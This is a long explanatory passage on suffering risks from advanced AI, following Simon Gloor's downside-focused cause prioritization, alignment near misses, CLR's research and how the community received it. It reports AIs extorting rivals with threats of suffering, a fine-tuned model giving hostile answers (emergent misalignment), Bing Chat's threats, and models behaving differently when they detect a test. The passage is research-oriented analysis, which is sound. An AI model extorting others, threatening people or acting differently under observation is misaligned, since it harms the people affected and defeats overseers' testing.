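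Recent work has not settled these questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey intended as a textbook chapter, gives digital labor and simulations as examples of s-risks in a short optional note. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) reported research on AI wellbeing that measures "good" and "bad" states in current models, but these measurements alone do not show that a model feels anything.

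### Several powerful AIs

Without a singleton, competition could produce suffering that nobody wants. Gloor imagines an automated economy that drifts away from the human goals it once served. He suspects such futures are especially likely to contain sentient processes, because agents surrounded by intelligent rivals must constantly model those rivals and react under time pressure, abilities that may be relevant to sentience.

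Bostrom describes a world in which most minds are computer copies of human brains that work constantly. If anxious or unhappy copies turned out to be more productive, competition would favor them. The economist Robin Hanson expects such copies to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument relies on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. They also report the researcher Carl Shulman's more hopeful argument that even a weak preference for pleasure could make happiness predominate overall if civilizations devote some resources to producing as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible per unit of energy.

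Conflict adds the risk of deliberate harm, which DiGiovanni calls agential s-risk, to the incidental kind that arises as a by-product. An AI that wants resources could threaten to create suffering unless a rival gives way. The threat gives it leverage only if the rival cares about suffering or must answer to someone who does. Aligning an AI with human values therefore makes it a target for such threats, whereas an AI that cares only about paperclips would have no reason of its own to give in.

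If the target gives in, the threatener has no need to create the suffering. The danger is that the target refuses after the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. Binding commitments can also cause conflict between parties that would both rather avoid it. Suppose two AIs can each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a disputed resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may commit before learning that the other has, and their successors will then demand a total of 120%.

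This has become the main concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the group Gloor worked with. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the group's primary concern as suffering that advanced AI systems deliberately create during conflict. The group's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation among powerful AIs.

### Four kinds of near miss

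A superintelligence with compassionate goals would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid suffering. For example, it might run fewer or less detailed simulations, and build slightly less efficient robots that are happy most of the time. This is Gloor's main reason for thinking alignment could be very good by downside-focused standards. His main worry is that alignment work also makes near misses more likely. These are failures that come close to human values but don't quite match them, and he describes four kinds.

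**Makers with cruel or confused values.** An AI might faithfully serve makers who follow a hateful ideology or have thought badly about ethics. The makers might also give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, which Sotala and Gloor think would practically guarantee widespread cruelty somewhere. If one in a million of eight billion people used their territory for torture, there would be about 8,000 such territories.

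People might fix an AI's definition of suffering too early and leave out minds they would have come to care about after more thought, such as insect-like digital minds. An AI with a random goal would ignore those minds too, but it would have less reason to create them. Humans value sentient life, so an AI with human values might fill its territory with nature simulations made for their beauty, or with virtual worlds whose characters can suffer.

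An AI could cause suffering because its goal was specified wrongly. If told to create as many happy minds as possible, it might misunderstand happiness and create vast numbers of minds that suffer at least some of the time. An AI that learns values from human history might give too much weight to values that people have since abandoned. Sotala and Gloor mention Victorian doctors who opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they considered preventing the "improper" dreams it might cause more important than preventing the pain.

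**An aligned AI that others can extort.** Alignment succeeds, but another AI threatens the aligned one with doing things that are terrible by human standards. The other AI might be a competitor on Earth or an alien AI encountered in space. Gloor counts this as a near miss because the threat would have no target if nobody had built an AI with human values.

### Why a few misses could matter more than all the others

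Gloor expects most errors in specifying human values to produce an AI whose goals are, for practical purposes, random and which causes about as much suffering as any other unaligned AI. But if an AI has an accurate representation of what humans value, *V*, a small error could make it maximize −*V* instead, which would be the worst possible use of that information. This error is possible only in an AI that has learned *V*.

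Tomasik calls this case SignFlip in an essay on his site Reducing Suffering. He regards it as a toy example because error-correcting memory and independent checks could catch a reversed sign. He also gives a real case in which a slightly wrong message did more harm than gibberish would have. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

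Tomasik's somewhat more realistic example, MisconfiguredMinds, resembles Gloor's misunderstood happiness. In it, an AI fills space with minds it thinks are happy but which suffer from depression, anxiety or other disorders. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the AI would not be trying to produce it. Such an AI might even understand human values well enough to prevent the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, whereas an indifferent AI might simulate them whenever that was useful. Tomasik therefore doubts that near misses as a group are clearly worse than unaligned AI.

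An illustration with invented numbers, which are not Gloor's, shows how a rare outcome can still determine whether alignment work is good. Suppose the work moves 10 percentage points of probability away from unaligned AI, and let the suffering in an unaligned future be 1. Of those points, 8 go to aligned AI, with suffering of 0.1. Another 1.9 go to harmless misses, "harmless" only in the sense that they are no worse than unaligned AI, with suffering of 1. The remaining 0.1 goes to terrible misses, with suffering of *X*. Before the work, these 10 points contribute 10 × 1 = 10 units. Afterward they contribute

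8 × 0.1 + 1.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *X* = 2.7 + 0.1*X*.

The work reduces expected suffering if a terrible miss contains less than *X* = 73 times the suffering of an unaligned future, and increases expected suffering if the ratio is higher. This threshold changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Value of *X* at which the work breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 73 |
| Aligned AI causes suffering of 0.5, not 0.1 | 41 |
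| Terrible misses get 0.5 points, harmless ones 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Terrible misses get 0.01 points, harmless ones 1.99 | 721 |
| Unaligned AI and harmless misses cause suffering of 0.2, not 1 | 8.2 |

MisconfiguredMinds might exceed the threshold through the number of minds alone, since the AI would devote its resources to making minds rather than make them only where they were useful. SignFlip would exceed it easily. For a rough calculation, Tomasik supposes the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it physically could. If unaligned AI also causes that amount, *X* for SignFlip is a million, and the work breaks even when only about one chance in 14 million goes to SignFlip. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for such an event. The calculation is a better argument for ruling out such errors than for or against alignment work as a whole.

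If a goal of creating a vast amount of happiness were reversed, little happiness could be lost compared with what might have been gained, because little of the possible happiness exists now. Someone who wants to minimize suffering has more to fear from a reversed goal, because the universe contains far less suffering than it could, so suffering could increase far more than it could be reduced.

### Does alignment work raise or lower the risk?

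Gloor thinks alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused people if those doing it pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. He expects the methods most likely to succeed to overlap considerably with those least likely to fail terribly. He warns that this overlap might shrink if researchers came to expect powerful AI soon and felt strong pressure to hurry.

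A participant in an EA Forum discussion questioned whether AI safety work is good even on average. The work makes it less likely that AI will kill everyone, but some futures in which that happens might involve no astronomical suffering. For example, a single AI might take over and have no interest in or use for sentient minds. Preventing that future might lead instead to one in which humans or their AIs cause suffering on a vast scale.

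The objection challenges Gloor's assumption that an indifferent AI would create a great deal of suffering as a by-product. In the illustration, if unaligned futures contained as little suffering as aligned ones, making aligned AI more likely would not reduce suffering, and any failed attempts at alignment that led to terrible outcomes would make alignment work harmful.

Another participant answered by comparing alignment to throwing darts. The bullseye stands for what people want, and some other parts of the board stand for terrible futures. A dart that misses the board stands for an AI with a random goal, which would almost certainly create neither happiness nor suffering, except perhaps its own. Improving a very bad aim could therefore do harm by bringing darts onto the board. But everyone who builds AI wants it to do what they intend, and this participant expected the most obvious techniques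 to land darts on the board without help from safety researchers, so better aim would mostly bring them closer to the bullseye.

One remaining objection is that even among AIs with values close to the intended target, one that shared more human values might create more sentient beings and face greater risks of conflict with other agents.

Tomasik describes the same problem with a curve of near-miss risk that peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment. The risk is close to zero if nobody does any alignment research, because AI would not be aimed at human values at all, and it is zero if alignment is perfect. The dartboard argument implies that the world is already past the peak, so further research lowers the risk. But the curve covers only near misses, and research that makes them more likely might still reduce suffering from other causes.

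By 2023 Gloor's position was more cautious. He thought it hard to tell whether additional alignment work raises or lowers s-risk, partly because AI companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped. He also thought the question mattered less than it seemed. Because the direction of the effect was so uncertain, its size was likely to be smaller than that of measures aimed specifically at s-risks, and a well-chosen combination of projects could support alignment and still reduce s-risks overall. Uncertainty about direction does shrink the expected effect, since possible gains and losses partly cancel, but the actual effect could still be a large benefit or a large harm.

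### What experiments on current models add

AI has already become malicious by accident, although the known cases are far milder than SignFlip. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on researchers who gave a language model extra training on code with security flaws. They asked it harmless questions, such as what it thought of AI and humans or what to do when bored. Its answers included enslaving humans, taking expired medication and killing one's husband. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment" because nobody had trained the model to give such answers.

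This makes accidental malice more plausible, since training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior made it hostile in unrelated conversations. But it is not evidence of a fully inverted goal, because the same model refused to give the researchers a recipe for napalm, which a system with reversed human values would presumably have supplied.

The text that models first learn from may also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that writing about AI can be self-fulfilling, making models that learn from it either more aligned or less aligned. Most alignment research has focused on later stages of training. Language models also pick up ideas about happiness, suffering and cruelty from human writing before anyone tries to align them. Their exposure to human ideas about happiness and suffering gives some support to the dartboard argument.

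The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on spite, sadism and punitiveness in language models. One of its examples is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that briefly tended to make threats. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) explain that the Center studies how such characters emerge and spread to new situations, especially when human supervision is weak. They expect that preventing malicious characters would reduce both extinction risk and s-risk. If so, this work would avoid much of the conflict between the two aims that the forum objection describes. But the Center acknowledges that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, and that researchers cannot yet examine the future systems that worry them.

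No one can infer the probability of a near miss from how often current models misbehave, either. On its *Alignment Science Blog*, the AI company Anthropic urges caution about the failure rates in its own tests, because its researchers deliberately searched for situations that produce failures. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

Work on conflict among AI systems remains more theoretical. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* studies bargaining methods that would make conflict less harmful to every side, and warns that AIs or the people directing them might make binding commitments that rule these methods out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) looks for specific ways interactions among AI agents could go wrong, and predicts that the most severe effects will come from increasingly powerful and autonomous agents. Like Gloor's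 map, it largely leaves out the benefits, such as the possibility that AI will help people and other AI systems cooperate.

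## What Gloor recommends, and how the community responded

Gloor's advice in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* follows from his worry about near misses in alignment. He recommends worst-case AI safety, which means advancing the approaches to alignment that look least likely to fail terribly. Alignment research was at an early stage in 2018, so he offered his choices of approach as informed guesses.

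### Safeguards against the worst failures

Several of his choices protect against mistakes in an AI's goals. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, which gives them longer to notice a flaw in its goals before the flaw shapes the future permanently. An approval-directed AI does what it estimates a human overseer would decide after thinking about the situation for a very long time. This guards against the errors of a hurried overseer, who may approve a plan that only looks harmless. Neither design helps if the overseer is cruel, because the AI would accept the overseer's corrections or do what the overseer would approve of, even when the result is cruel.

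Gloor also suggests first building a limited, low-impact AI without a full account of human values. It would make the world more stable, prevent arms races, and give people time to decide what to do next. He considers it very important that early designs, which may be flawed or incomplete, do not attempt to specify human values in full, because an AI that doesn't fully represent those values cannot reverse them by accident. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point.

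Upside-focused people would wait longer for a utopia under this plan, but they would lose little by Bostrom's estimate of the value lost to delay. A harder, practical problem is that a system that can stop rival states or companies from racing must have a great deal of influence, which is hard to reconcile with being low-impact. Whoever controlled it would also gain power over everyone else.

Research on bargaining and decision theory is meant to prevent extortion and destructive conflict between AIs. Gloor hopes the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, will show how to build AIs that reliably reach outcomes that benefit every party. AI policy is meant to help developers cooperate and avoid an arms race that would rush their designs, which would give the other safeguards a better chance of being ready in time. Gloor thinks such work would be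 exceptionally good from all perspectives and urges people with the right skills to give it very high priority.

Gloor expects upside-focused researchers to favor most of these safeguards too, because several layers of protection are sensible when a problem is complex and unfamiliar. Once the obvious worst failures are fixed, however, upside-focused people may turn to other parts of alignment, while downside-focused people still consider it vital to reduce the probability of such failures from very small to extremely small.

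The invented numbers used earlier for near misses show why. Terrible misses had a probability of 0.1%. Suppose such a miss contains 1,000 times the suffering of an unaligned future. Cutting its probability to 0.01%, with the other 0.09 points going to harmless misses, removes 0.09 × 999, or about 90 units of expected suffering. Moving 8 points from unaligned AI to aligned AI removes only 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 units. Someone who mainly wants a utopia would still prefer to add one percentage point to the chance of full success if a utopia is worth more than about 90 of these units.

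### The measures Gloor added in 2023

In 2023 Gloor asked alignment researchers to spend some of their time on s-risks. He conceded that reducing s-risks seems to require forecasting further ahead than other work in effective altruism, past the arrival of AI that transforms the world. But he argued that agents are more predictable than events, because an agent keeps pursuing its goals in many different circumstances. People who shape the goals and reasoning of the first very powerful AIs could therefore influence the distant future without forecasting it in detail. They would still need to know which features of an AI reliably make suffering more or less likely, and Gloor admitted that much about this remains uncertain.

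He proposed several targets:

- Keep an AI's goals far from their harmful inverse, so that no small error could produce an AI that pursues what people most want to avoid. The technical name is hyperexistential separation.
- Train early AI systems to reason only about the near term, or otherwise keep them from modeling distant superintelligences. An AI that never thinks about such agents gives them less opportunity to threaten it.
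- Prevent the emergence of powerful AIs that single-mindedly pursue some outcome, especially if they have little to lose. An AI that wants only paperclips considers an empty universe and a human utopia about equally bad, so it might take reckless risks when bargaining.
- Prevent malevolent or antisocial motives. Researchers might study why such traits evolved in humans, then design training environments that don't reward them.
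- If several AIs become powerful at about the same time, steer them toward being similar to one another and better coordinated.

These measures do not depend on alignment succeeding. Someone who expects it to fail can still try to influence which kind of misaligned AI results.

The founders of the s-risk field came to it because their values led them to ask which outcomes would be worst, not because they had the skills to prevent those outcomes. Gloor therefore appealed to alignment researchers. The most promising measures often require a detailed understanding of how AI systems work and how developers train them, which alignment researchers are more likely to have. He particularly wanted people who also think about the wider strategic picture, and warned them not to assume that existing s-risk researchers had everything covered. He added that it might be too early for some of the work, but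 that alignment researchers would be the first to notice when it became feasible.

### Where the two families agree

The table shows how the main options rate under the two families of value systems. Most ratings are Gloor's, but the upside-focused ratings for recovery and targeted work are inferences from his argument.

| Option | Upside-focused views | Downside-focused views |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from causes other than AI | High priority | Unpromising, perhaps slightly harmful |
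| Aiding recovery after a collapse | Good, since a great future stays possible | Harmful if it has no other effect, unclear in practice |
| AI alignment | Very good | Neutral or slightly good by default, very good with great care about the worst failures |
| AI policy | Very good | Very good |
| Targeted work on s-risks | Good if it leaves a future's happiness intact, but seldom the first choice | First priority |

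Downside-focused and upside-focused value systems disagree about targeted work only when it is crude. Nearly everyone would want to end the misery in an otherwise very good future, but few would want to do so by preventing that future and all its happiness.

Gloor suggested in 2018 that even upside-focused people probably have at least as much reason to improve the future as to prevent extinction. *The basic case for better futures*, which the research organization Forethought published in 2025, supports this without giving suffering any special weight. In its model, *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. If *S* is 95% and *F* is 5%, raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the value of the future. Raising *F* by one point adds 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, which is 19 times as much.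 The ratio is 1.3 if *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%, and 99 if *S* is 99% and *F* is 1%.

Work on survival and work on flourishing may also differ in how neglected and how tractable they are. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. There is no comparable demand for putting distant galaxies to good use. Forethought's researchers guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these factors roughly cancel, leaving the difference in scale, which they estimate at about a hundredfold. They think their case is most likely to fail on tractability. A new field may take years to produce results, and superintelligence may arrive first.

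Survival may also be worth less in the worlds where an intervention secures it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. The expected *F* is 10%. But if an intervention prevents a catastrophe, the odds are 38 to 2 that the world is badly run, and the expected *F* is only 1.9%.

However, *F* could rise without any reduction in suffering. It could go from 5% to 6% because happy worlds became happier, which would matter little to a downside-focused person. The model also assumes that *F* is positive, which some downside-focused people would reject. The two approaches overlap more in practice. For example, Forethought's researchers want AI to have goals that would still lead to a good future if it escaped human control, which is close to Gloor's idea of designs that fail safely.

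### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Many people who have studied population ethics, the branch of philosophy about the value of creating lives, remain unsure which of these families to accept. Gloor advises them to weigh further reflection against acting on their current beliefs. They can study population ethics itself, or ask what they are uncertain about and whether there is a single correct answer.

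Gloor imagines an ideal form of reflection in which copies of his mind talk with the best philosophers, question superintelligent advisers and live with different moral intuitions. He would also need a rule for combining the copies' conclusions if they disagreed. He expects such a process to lead different people to different stable positions, and doubts that anyone would choose a procedure that might lead them to a view they had already ruled out. He therefore does not think deferring to reflection is always prudent.

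Someone who has to act now needs a way to combine views. The simplest is to multiply what is at stake on each view by one's credence in that view and add the results. Gloor gives this method some weight but finds it unconvincing overall because it predictably favors upside-focused views, on which there are vast amounts of happiness to gain. Suppose a project to prevent extinction is worth 1,000,000 units on an upside-focused view and −1,000 on a downside-focused one. Someone with only 1% credence in the upside-focused view would get 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 9,010 and support the project, although they are 99% confident that it does harm. The method most favors extreme views, such as one on which only happiness counts.

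This result assumes that a unit on one view equals a unit on the other, which neither view implies. If each downside-focused unit counted 100 times as much, the total would be −89,000 and the project would look terrible. The objection to simple expected value is therefore mainly that an arbitrary choice of scale decides the answer, rather than that the method must favor upside-focused views.

Gloor gives more weight to an imagined moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Downside-focused delegates would reject the project if they held 99 of the 100 seats. If the two groups held 50 each, they might agree to prevent extinction and also fund s-risk work. The outcome depends on how the delegates bargain, and Gloor sets no rules for that. He also mentions variance voting, a method from the philosopher William MacAskill that rescales the views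 so that none wins merely because its numbers are larger.

### The case for cooperation

Gloor argues that even people who are certain of their values have reasons to help others pursue theirs, drawing on common sense, Kant's ethics, the philosopher Derek Parfit and decision theory. If many people reason alike, each is in effect choosing a policy for all of them, and a policy of mutual help leaves everyone better off than one of mutual obstruction. He recommends giving extra weight to projects that people with other values favor and less to projects they oppose, according to how many people, or potential allies, hold those values.

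Gloor recommends a shared portfolio of work on AI strategy and AI safety, with attention to the worst failures, and efforts to build healthy communities around these fields. It could also include work on international cooperation, institutional decision-making and concern for nonhuman minds. He thinks work to prevent extinction can be part of a fair compromise, but its supporters should offset any expected harm to downside-focused values with targeted work on s-risks. Not everyone has to work on everything, because Gloor thinks talent and motivation can make up for a 10- to 100-fold difference in effectiveness.

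He also considers a more ambitious rule, under which everyone could support the views on population ethics that people would reach after long reflection, weighted by how many would reach each one, instead of each person settling the question alone. Nobody would have a reason to seek gains for their own side. But the weights would be hard to agree on, since people tend to expect others to come around to their own view. Gloor's impression is that more people end up with upside-focused or strongly extinction-averse values, so the rule might give his own side the smaller share.

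In 2023 he compared people who hope to create a vast, happy future to parents who want many children. He said such parents have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions so that none of their children ends up predictably unhappy, and that people who want a vast population have a similar responsibility to avoid causing s-risks by accident.

An early test of cooperation came in November 2018, when a commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* asked whether the new fund would consider extinction better than a future with 10 billion happy individuals for every unhappy one. The foundation was the parent organization of Gloor's research group, and Gloor was one of the fund's three managers. One manager replied that some of them personally held that view, but that it would not affect grants because the fund avoided projects that were weakly good on some plausible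 views and very bad on others. Another reply on the fund's behalf qualified this, saying that shifting some probability from s-risks toward extinction could be justified for futures that nearly everyone considers terrible, or for those that contain most of the expected harm.

The two camps later negotiated over how to write about these subjects. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019), Nick Beckstead, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, drew up guidelines that encouraged authors to highlight priorities important to people concerned with s-risks. The Center's own guidelines asked for more nuance about pessimistic views of the future. In the forum discussion of the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans, a commenter welcomed Beckstead's guidelines but said the arrangement had previously looked like a fairly one-sided compromise in return for grants. According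 to a comment in the same discussion, people who weigh happiness and suffering equally should care about flawed futures anyway, so mentioning them is a small concession, while suffering-focused people had to play down their own views. The complaint is reasonable if one side makes most of the concessions, although cooperation requires only that both sides gain.

### How people received the essay

The first commenters on the forum mostly admired the essay. One said it was longer than most journal articles and wondered whether its length was a forum record. Another adopted the term "downside-focused" and thought it should replace both "negative", which they said described nothing, and "suffering-focused", which they found too intense for some settings. The main dissent came from the commenter who thought the distinction grouped together views with too little in common.

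Some people found the term "downside-focused" useful for the reason Gloor gave, that it sorts views by their practical priorities. In a later forum exchange, one writer described being close to 50% downside-focused while working mainly on other risks, and explained that a person can give suffering extra weight and still conclude, given the facts, that something else is more urgent.

Gloor's own organization made the clearest use of the essay. Torges and Vollmer's *Our plans for 2019* (2018) listed it among five notable research publications of the year. When a forum reader asked what set the foundation's research apart, a reply on behalf of the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) pointed to its philosophical focus, which in practice meant conflict involving AI, and cited the essay as background. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *First application round of the EAF Fund* (2019) referred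 applicants to the essay's section on AI alignment for an explanation of the fund's mission. The fund had about $800,000 available but made only six grants in 2019, totaling $221,306. The Center on Long-Term Risk also listed the essay first among three pieces explaining its strategy.

These references show that the organization used the essay to explain itself, but they are weak evidence that it persuaded outsiders. A list of forum posts and comments that link to the essay had 17 entries by August 2026. Seven are from 2018, including several of the foundation's own announcements and comments under them. Later entries include a 2024 reading list on long reflection and a comment from August 24, 2026, under a reply to the cluelessness objection. People have occasionally returned to the essay, some of them to argue with it. Gloor wrote in 2023 that parts of the discussion would feel a bit dated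 but that it still covered the most significant considerations.

### Where the Center on Long-Term Risk stands now

The Center on Long-Term Risk became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the Effective Altruism Foundation ceased operations in 2025, according to the Center's *Transparency* page. The Center's main ethical aim is still to reduce involuntary suffering. Its *About us* page combines that aim with pluralism about values and a strong focus on cooperation, much as Gloor did.

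The Center on Long-Term Risk's research now has two main parts, according to its *Research* page. One concerns the personas that language models take on. In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction during training that explicitly asks for an unwanted trait, then remove it when they use the model. The model then shows much less of the trait than it would after ordinary training, apparently because the instruction already accounts for the behavior, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. However, prompts similar to the instruction can still bring the trait out. The team has decided to narrow this work to malevolent personas, according to the center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

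The other part concerns safe Pareto improvements, the bargaining methods in DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center published in April 2026. The Center's researchers have begun testing whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. Very limited staff capacity has held this work back. Of the eight fellows who joined the Center's 2026 summer program, six worked on personas and one on bargaining.

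Gloor included bargaining among his recommendations in 2018 and malevolent motives among his targets in 2023. The Center on Long-Term Risk has similar priorities, but this does not show that his writing set them, because he and the Center's researchers had been exchanging ideas for years. The Center has given less prominence to some of his other concerns. In its plans for 2020, it listed near misses among the topics it considered very important but had left out of its main research agenda.

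Some research connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk challenges the essay's starting point. In a 2025 paper that the Center lists among its outputs, Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé develop ways for altruists to set aside consequences they have no idea how to judge. They argue that this approach favors helping in the near term over trying to shape the far future.
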